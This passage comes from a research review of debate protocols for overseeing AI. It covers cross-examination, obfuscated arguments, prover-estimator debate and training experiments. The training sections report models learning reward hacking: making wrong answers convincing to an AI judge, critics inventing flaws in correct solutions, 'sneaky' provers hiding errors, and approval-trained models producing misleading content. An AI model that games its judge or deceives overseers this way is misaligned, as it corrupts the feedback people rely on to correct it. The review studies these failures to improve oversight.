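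Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran similar debates between AI models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. A program compared each quotation with the text and marked it verified or unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only the verified ones.

| Study | Debaters or consultants | Judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
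| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Consultants also had verified quotations, so the quotations alone can't explain why debate usually did better. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants revealed more of the story than human debaters, 5.8% compared with 3.5%. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a deceptive consultant. An opposing debater would have had a reason to quote that evidence.

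Debate had no such advantage when GPT-4 took the place of human debaters. GPT-4 provided fewer useful quotations than people did and often repeated ones it had already used. It was also bad at defending false answers, which made it less likely to mislead the judge as a consultant.

Khan and colleagues then made their AI debaters more persuasive, for example by having a model write several versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants, who have no opponent, made them less accurate. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for models that were more persuasive overall.

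These judges rarely had a misconception to overcome. The stories were fictional, and in 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates the judge started out 45% to 55% confident in an answer. Even so, the researchers attributed about seven of the wrong verdicts in human debates (29%) partly to a deceptive debater playing on the judge's false intuition. The honest side had also made poor use of the evidence in 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict.

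The models in both studies are now several generations old. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which judges also did better with debate than with consultancy, though the gains were smaller on tasks without a hidden text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given skill gap between the overseer and the AI, but success rates fell in all four games as the AI grew stronger.

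The newest test, by Carro and colleagues, used debates about little-known technologies, with no hidden story. Debate helped people more reliably than it helped AI judges. People who were very confident after a debate were more likely to be right, so their confidence was somewhat useful for deciding which verdicts to trust.

### Holding a debater to one definition

A deceptive debater can change what its own words mean, whereas the words of a quotation are fixed. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that they ran into this problem in late 2019, when they asked people to debate tricky physics questions. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In free-form debates, even clever judges who spent about an hour could not reliably find the right answer, because deceptive debaters dodged questions and steered attention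 away from weak points.

The researchers then made each round focus on one disputed claim. This stopped debaters from changing the subject, but they could still exploit ambiguous words. One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. The deceptive debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows.

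"The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone does displace more water as it sinks, but this doesn't make the tub overflow, because the water only fills the space that the air used to take up. The tub would overflow only if the ice and air together displaced more water, and they don't. The deceiver uses the first meaning to defend the claim about displacement and the second to defend the claim that the tub overflows. An honest debater can explain the switch, but in Barnes and colleagues' debates, explaining it within a few hundred characters did not work reliably.

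Their solution was cross-examination. The honest debater asks a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate a question, such as "Does 'the iceberg' include the air?" The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the honest debater will attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If it says the iceberg is only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step to the overflowing tub. If it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim about displacement. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the contradiction to the judge. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the relevant answers.

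A deceptive debater can cross-examine its opponent too, but this should do less damage because a sound argument has at least one meaning under which every step holds, and the honest debater can stick to that meaning.

Researchers can save an earlier copy of an AI but not of a person, so Barnes and colleagues approximated the rule. If a debater seemed to have changed their answer, they returned to the earlier round and replayed the debate from there. They reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice but gave no success rates, and they thought a sufficiently evasive debater might still defeat it.

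### Errors that nobody can find

Cross-examination works if the honest debater knows where the argument fails. Barnes and colleagues next had trouble with arguments too large for either debater to understand fully. Under their rules, the judge assumed an argument was sound if the opponent couldn't show a flaw, so a dishonest debater could win with a huge argument containing one well-hidden mistake.

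Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrate it with prime numbers. A quick test can show that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime without finding its factors, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find those factors quickly if the number is the product of two large, well-chosen primes.

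Suppose a deceptive debater claims that such a number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains an actual factor. Both debaters know this is false, but neither knows which range contains the factor. An honest debater that picks a range at random has a one in ten chance of being right. If the deceptive debater then divides the chosen range into ten, and repeats this with the next range chosen, the honest debater's chance of reaching the error falls to one in 1,000.

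The honest debater can tell the judge there must be a mistake somewhere, but a deceptive debater can say the same about a sound argument. In this example, the honest debater could try to explain the quick test instead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation also emerged naturally in earlier experiments by Barnes, so it doesn't require a puzzle built from cryptography.

One way to avoid the problem is to make debaters write out the complete argument in steps the judge could check. In an earlier protocol of this kind, an honest debater with limited computing power can always win. But writing out a very long argument gives up the main benefit of debate, which is that the debaters examine only a small part of the argument.

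### Asking how likely each step is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative, prover-estimator debate, in which one AI, the prover, defends an answer and another, the estimator, estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The estimator does not have to find the error.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the correct answer is yes. The rules then draw "yes" or "no" at random according to that probability, and the prover earns a small reward if the result matches its answer.
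2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together. If these imply a different probability for the main claim from the one it gave before, the prover gains or loses points depending on whether it named the right direction.
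4. The prover chooses one subclaim to pursue, and the debaters repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. Once the subclaim is small enough, the judge decides whether it is true. The prover gains points if it correctly said that the estimator's last probability was too high or too low, and loses points if it was wrong.

The estimator's score is always the opposite of the prover's. Before any adjustment for the round, the prover's score at the last step is

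score = a × (truth − p)

Here p is the estimator's probability, and truth is 1 if the judge accepts the subclaim and 0 if not. The prover chooses a = 1 to say p is too low, −1 to say it is too high, and 0 to say it is about right.

In the example with ten ranges, an honest estimator can say that the number is certainly not prime, that exactly one range contains a factor, and that each claim of "no factor in this range" therefore has a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a range at random and says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points otherwise, for an average of zero. Saying 90% is too high also averages zero. So the prover gains nothing on average from an error it can't locate, even if the estimator can't locate it either.

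Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any given prover, an estimator exists whose probabilities the prover can't reliably distinguish from the truth. The estimator needs a limited multiple of the prover's computing power, but that multiple includes a factor of 8 for each subclaim. Together, these factors come to 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so the prover can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

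### Arguments that depend on every step

A deceptive estimator can use the same method against a true claim. Suppose the number is prime, but the estimator insists that one of the ten ranges contains a factor. It again gives each range a 90% chance of having none. The prover can choose any range and say that 90% is too low, but gains only 0.1 points, even though the estimator was completely wrong about the main claim. If the prover divides that range into ten smaller ones, the estimator can say 99% for each, and the gain shrinks to 0.01.

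The protocol makes later rounds worth more points, but this helps only if errors don't shrink too quickly from one round to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that an honest prover can find a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together. An argument that needs all ten subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10, because a 1% chance of error in each could add up to a 10% chance of error in the conclusion.

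More evidence doesn't necessarily increase ρ. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, so ρ is only about 4. If only 50 support it, one mistake is enough to change the conclusion, and ρ is 50.

An honest estimator can defeat a false argument whether or not the argument is stable, but the protocol rejects a true claim if the only available argument for it is too unstable. A judge using this method would accept fewer falsehoods, but could also miss some counterintuitive truths that depend on a long chain of reasoning. The explanation of the balloon has only a few steps, so it would not be affected much. The problem is greater for a mathematical proof with 1,000 necessary steps, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check such proofs instead.

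The guarantee applies on average over many questions, so it doesn't ensure a correct result in every debate. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability, along with the main theorem, which the error had affected.

### Objecting to a fragile argument

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. The first debater breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second debater calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in them. If the sensitivity exceeds a preset limit, the first debater loses immediately. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the process repeats on that subclaim.

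If the first debater claims that 66 of 99 studies support its conclusion when fewer than half do, it must have miscounted at least 17 of the 66. The second debater therefore has at least a one in four chance of finding an error by picking one of the 66 at random. Hiding the errors doesn't help the first debater, because the second doesn't need to know which studies were miscounted.

With a sensitivity limit of 4 and three levels of subclaims, a single debate has at least a 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, chance of catching a false answer. About 300 independent debates would catch it with 99% probability. Checking every subclaim at the lowest level would take 99³, or 970,299, checks.

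Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one applies to every individual question and doesn't require the second debater to adapt to the first one's strategy. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it learns about the judge's views only by asking questions. Further progress would therefore require some other knowledge of how the judge decides.

Both protocols have mathematical proofs, but the proofs don't show that language models will follow the best strategies. They also define the correct answer in terms of the judge's answers to the smallest questions. If the judge has a misconception about one of those questions, the protocol can reach the wrong answer even when it works as intended.

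### When the judge is wrong about the small claims

Irving and colleagues suggest that a majority vote among several judges might reduce bias. This works well for random mistakes. If 11 judges decide independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time. But if a shared misconception makes each judge right only 30% of the time, the majority is right just 8% of the time.

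Narrowing a dispute can also make a rare misconception more harmful. A judge may answer 99% of everyday questions correctly, but a deceptive debater can steer the debate toward the other 1%. In the balloon debate, it could make the outcome depend on whether loose objects always move toward the back of an accelerating car. An honest debater then needs a different argument for the same conclusion, perhaps one based on which way a bubble moves in a bottle of water, which the judge may get right.

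In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), UK AISI proposes a rule that would force debaters to find such routes. The rule assumes that the judge is wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, but not that anyone knows which ones. One debater tries to establish a claim, and the other may replace the judge's answers to any questions it chooses, up to that fraction. If ε is 1%, the opponent could replace the answers to 100 out of 10,000 typical questions.

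If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the first debater wins only if it has an argument that survives every permitted set of replacements. An argument that depends on one answer would usually fail, but one with several independent routes to the same conclusion might succeed because the opponent may not be able to block them all.

The opponent can't list every question whose answer it wants to replace, since there could be too many. UK AISI suggests saving a copy of the opponent at the start, as in cross-examination, and asking it about each question separately. The copy starts afresh each time, so it can't change its policy as the debate develops. Testing the copy on a random sample of questions would show whether it was rejecting too many answers. But the copy would have to work out much of its strategy in advance, and UK AISI has not found a way to avoid this.

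It is also unclear which set of questions the 1% refers to. If it means all the questions people normally face, a reader's objection to the proposal suggests a serious problem. Questions about objects in accelerating cars are a tiny fraction of these, so the opponent could replace every answer on the subject, and the honest debater could never establish that the balloon moves forward.

Counting only the questions that come up at the end of debates would prevent this, because the opponent could replace only a few of the answers about cars. But it would require the judge to answer 99% of the questions that debaters select correctly, and deceptive debaters will select the ones that judges tend to get wrong.

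Researchers can collect those final questions by watching trained debaters. To measure how often the judge is wrong about them, they would need more reliable answers for comparison. A reply to the proposal suggests getting these from larger teams with more expertise and time. It also suggests raising ε until the protocol stops being useful, then lowering it slightly. This would show how much error the method can tolerate, not how often judges make mistakes.

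## Does training debaters to win favour honest arguments?

Training determines which of the permitted moves debaters learn to use. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method in which a model argues against a copy of itself and becomes more likely to repeat whatever persuaded the judge. If a sympathetic opening helps true and false refutations equally, with each winning 10 more debates in every 100, the model will learn to use it for both.

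A model that chooses its own answer can also win more often by being right more often, but it may improve faster by learning to get wrong answers past the judge. Suppose it answers 70% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, so it wins 71% of the time. Getting another 5% of the questions right would raise its win rate to 72.5%, while a trick that makes the judge accept 60% of its wrong answers would raise it to 74%.

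### Training on assigned sides

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about stories the judge hadn't read. The model argued for both right and wrong answers, and its only reward was the judge's confidence in the answer it defended. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo. Training the debater made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, but training a consultant the same way brought no such gain.

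After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while consultants seemed to quote fewer. The debaters that did best with the training judge also did best with another model, GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of the training judge.

Refutation contributed little to these results. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates, and 75% of the time after reading speeches for both answers from consultants who hadn't seen each other's arguments. Having evidence for both answers seems to have helped judges more than the replies did, so the experiment is weak evidence that training produces better honest refutations.

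### Training against a weaker judge

The most detailed test so far comes from Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained on competition mathematics. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. In the debate version, one copy of the model solved a problem and another, the critic, argued that the solution was wrong. The judge then gave eight verdicts on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

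The researchers compared this with training the solver on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and with training it on the correct answers. In the first two versions, they used the correct answers only to measure progress.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
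| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training with a judge alone and training with correct answers. That percentage is uncertain, because it depends on a 2-point difference and a single training run with correct answers. The results later in training matter more. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became steadily less accurate as the solver learned to make wrong answers convincing, but adding a critic kept them reliable for much longer. Developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't get worse if they train for too long.

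Simpler changes did not help. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster. Seeing both sides had helped Arnesen and colleagues' judge, but a side-by-side comparison evidently doesn't protect a judge from a model that is being trained to win the comparison.

### Correct answers and dishonest critics

The critic's job in this experiment is close to refutation framing, because the critic always tells the judge that the solver's answer is mistaken. When the solver is right, the critic has to write a false refutation.

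Training did not make the critics honest. Under one set of instructions, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions, and under another, to present the strongest case against every solution. It ended up behaving the same way under both, because attacking brought more reward. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely later, so the judge lost a useful signal.

The trained critics found real gaps in solutions, but they also raised trivial objections and relied on emphatic presentation. In early experiments with no limit on critique length, the critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge, and accuracy fell sharply. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. However, an honest critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

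Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title, accept that the critic may lie. After training, they use only the solver's first answer, so the critic matters only for its effect on the solver. This can work as long as lies succeed less often than honest criticism. If a critic defeats 40% of right solutions and 70% of wrong ones, the solver wins 60% of the time when right and 30% when wrong, so it still gains by finding the right answer.

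The reward also taught the solver to ignore an instruction to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started very low but rose to about the same peak as before. In a test with a weakened judge, the researchers told the critic to mislead as well. The solver still improved, but the critic kept inventing flaws and the judge kept believing many of them. Training therefore favoured true answers from the solver but did not favour honest arguments from the critic.

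### Learning to criticise and learning to convince

An honest debater must recognise the truth and also get the judge to accept it. Kenton and colleagues separated these skills in two further experiments, in which they trained only the critic and used the correct answers to calculate its reward. In one, they rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, which it learned to do reasonably well. In the other, they rewarded it only if the judge reached the correct verdict after reading what it wrote, and it improved slowly.

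The critic evidently learned to recognise right answers better than it learned to convince the judge of them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too hard to sway, or too inconsistent, for the critic to learn from. They conclude that persuading a judge of the truth is considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's weaknesses. This is plausible, but the rewards in the different experiments aren't directly comparable, so the size of the difference is unknown.

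This puts an honest debater facing a misconception at a disadvantage. The debater can know that the balloon moves forward without knowing which explanation will change a particular judge's mind. A deceptive debater who attacks the true explanation only has to make the judge doubt one step of it.

Tricks that exploit a judge may also generalise to new problems more easily than mathematical skills do. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, the solver that learned from correct answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The gap was smaller when the reward came from the judge. They suggest that a solver can exploit the same weakness in a judge on many questions, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some.

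It is unclear how much the critic needs to learn. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but choosing the most effective critiques did not measurably improve accuracy further. But Kenton and colleagues found in early tests that untrained critics did no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment's main tests covered only 28 questions and usually selected the best of 10 or 20 attempts, so its solvers may not have learned enough tricks to need a better critic.

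Protocols with mathematical guarantees also have to be learnable. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two 1-billion-parameter models to use prover-estimator debate on reading questions and report that the models failed to learn truthful reasoning. They attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, but the models were so small that the result is weak evidence about what capable ones would do.

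### When a critic gives the judge better information

Training can reward true answers only if the judge recognises them often enough. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested whether judges could do this, without training any models, on programming problems and logic puzzles whose answers a computer can check. One model proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

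Debate helped in three of the five pairings of debaters and judges, reducing the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how often they rejected right ones. Accepting wrong answers is the more important error to reduce in training, because it rewards the model for giving them.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. The table gives their judges' scores. Each score is the average of how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, and a perfect score is 1.

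| Task | Debater / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
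| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. In one of those five, gpt-oss on mathematics, consultancy had made the judge do worse than it would have by looking at the answer alone, and debate only brought it back to that level.

In the original five pairings, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising right answers and the judge checked what the critic said. Judges in the other pairings often summarised the critic's argument instead of checking it. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

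Even judges that benefited from the critic may have relied on it too much. In the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, the share of relevant cases it identified, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Harder questions probably explain part of that drop. But a critic rewarded for attacking every answer would be wrong more often than these critics, which were free to agree with a right answer.

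### Training solutions to be easy to check

An earlier study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), trained both a model that solved school mathematics problems and a smaller model, the verifier, that checked the solutions. The first model was rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers used the known answers to train a new verifier on solutions from both roles.

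Training made the verifiers harder to fool and the honest, "helpful" solutions easier for people to check. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged these more accurately and quickly after later rounds. Training also improved the deceptive, "sneaky" solutions by making their errors subtler. Contractors became worse at judging them, although that result comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws.

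A model trained only to be correct solved more problems than one also trained to write clear solutions, but people found its solutions harder to check. The researchers call this loss of accuracy from training for clarity a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, reproduced it with smaller models. Their solver reached 57.0% accuracy when they trained it only for correctness, compared with 22.3% under a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues'.

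Kim and Lee then left the solver unchanged and trained a second model to rewrite its solutions for the verifier, which kept accuracy at 56.9%. An honest debater could likewise work out the answer first and learn to explain it separately. But they did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check, so they did not replicate the most encouraging part of the earlier result.

### When the judge expects the wrong answer

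Honest arguments have an advantage in mathematics and code, because a judge can often check a step by calculating. Training on an audience's approval can have different results in other subjects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that simulated audiences would prefer to a rival version. Misleading or otherwise harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

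Most of these increases were small in absolute terms. For example, misrepresentation in one model's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. The rivals also couldn't reply to each other, so the experiment only shows the effects of competing for approval without a critic. A debate might have prevented some of the harm.

A critic may not be enough if the judge starts with a misconception. If a solver faced judges who changed their minds as often as those in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 debates, its chances of winning would be:

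| Solver's strategy | Judge starts out right | Judge starts out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Give the true answer | 85% | 45% |
| Give the answer the judge expects | 85% | 55% |

In every case, telling judges what they expect does at least as well as arguing honestly, so training would favour it even though the debates give the truth an advantage overall. To reverse this, honest debaters would have to persuade more than half of the judges who start out wrong. Training might make them good enough to do that, but Kenton and colleagues' critic improved slowly, which is a reason for doubt.

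### A training experiment with misconceptions

Researchers could test this with simple physics questions, such as which way the balloon and the ball move, and use a simulator to find the right answers. They would first ask an AI judge each question several times without a debate, then select equal numbers of questions on which it was confidently right and confidently wrong. Using the judge's own misconceptions would be better than assigning it false beliefs, because telling the judge to hold a belief may also discourage it from changing that belief.

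Carro and colleagues wrote ten specific claims about each of ten topics, so that a judge's general belief about a topic would influence its answers to all ten claims about it. The physics experiment could organise its questions the same way and keep whole topics out of training, to test whether debaters had learned to explain physics or had only memorised answers that won.

The researchers would train four versions of the solver, each with a different source of reward: the judge alone, the judge after a text debate, the judge after a debate in which it could run tests in the simulator, and the correct answers. Comparing the two debate versions would show whether verifiable demonstrations help the solver keep giving true answers as it trains.

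At several points, the researchers would also have the debaters argue assigned sides of new questions. Suppose that at first honest debaters correct 45% of mistaken judgments and deceptive debaters overturn 15% of correct ones, which gives a sensitivity (d') of about 0.9. If training raises these rates to 60% and 27%, d' hardly changes. If training raises the honest debaters' rate to 60% but leaves the deceptive debaters' rate at 15%, d' rises to about 1.3, and training has favoured honest arguments.

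In both cases, a solver would now do better by giving mistaken judges the true answer, because honest debaters persuade those judges more than half the time. The experiment should therefore report the solver's accuracy separately from the judge's sensitivity. It should also split accuracy by whether the judge was initially right or wrong, to reveal a solver that had merely learned to contradict the judge.

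To find out which techniques were responsible, the researchers could rewrite some of the trained debaters' speeches without refutation framing, staged prediction failures or bridging analogies, and compare how much this hurt each side. Detecting a 10-point change in the truth advantage would again take more than 3,000 verdicts, and each version would need several training runs. People and a different AI model should also judge some of the debates, since a debater can learn arguments that persuade only one judge.
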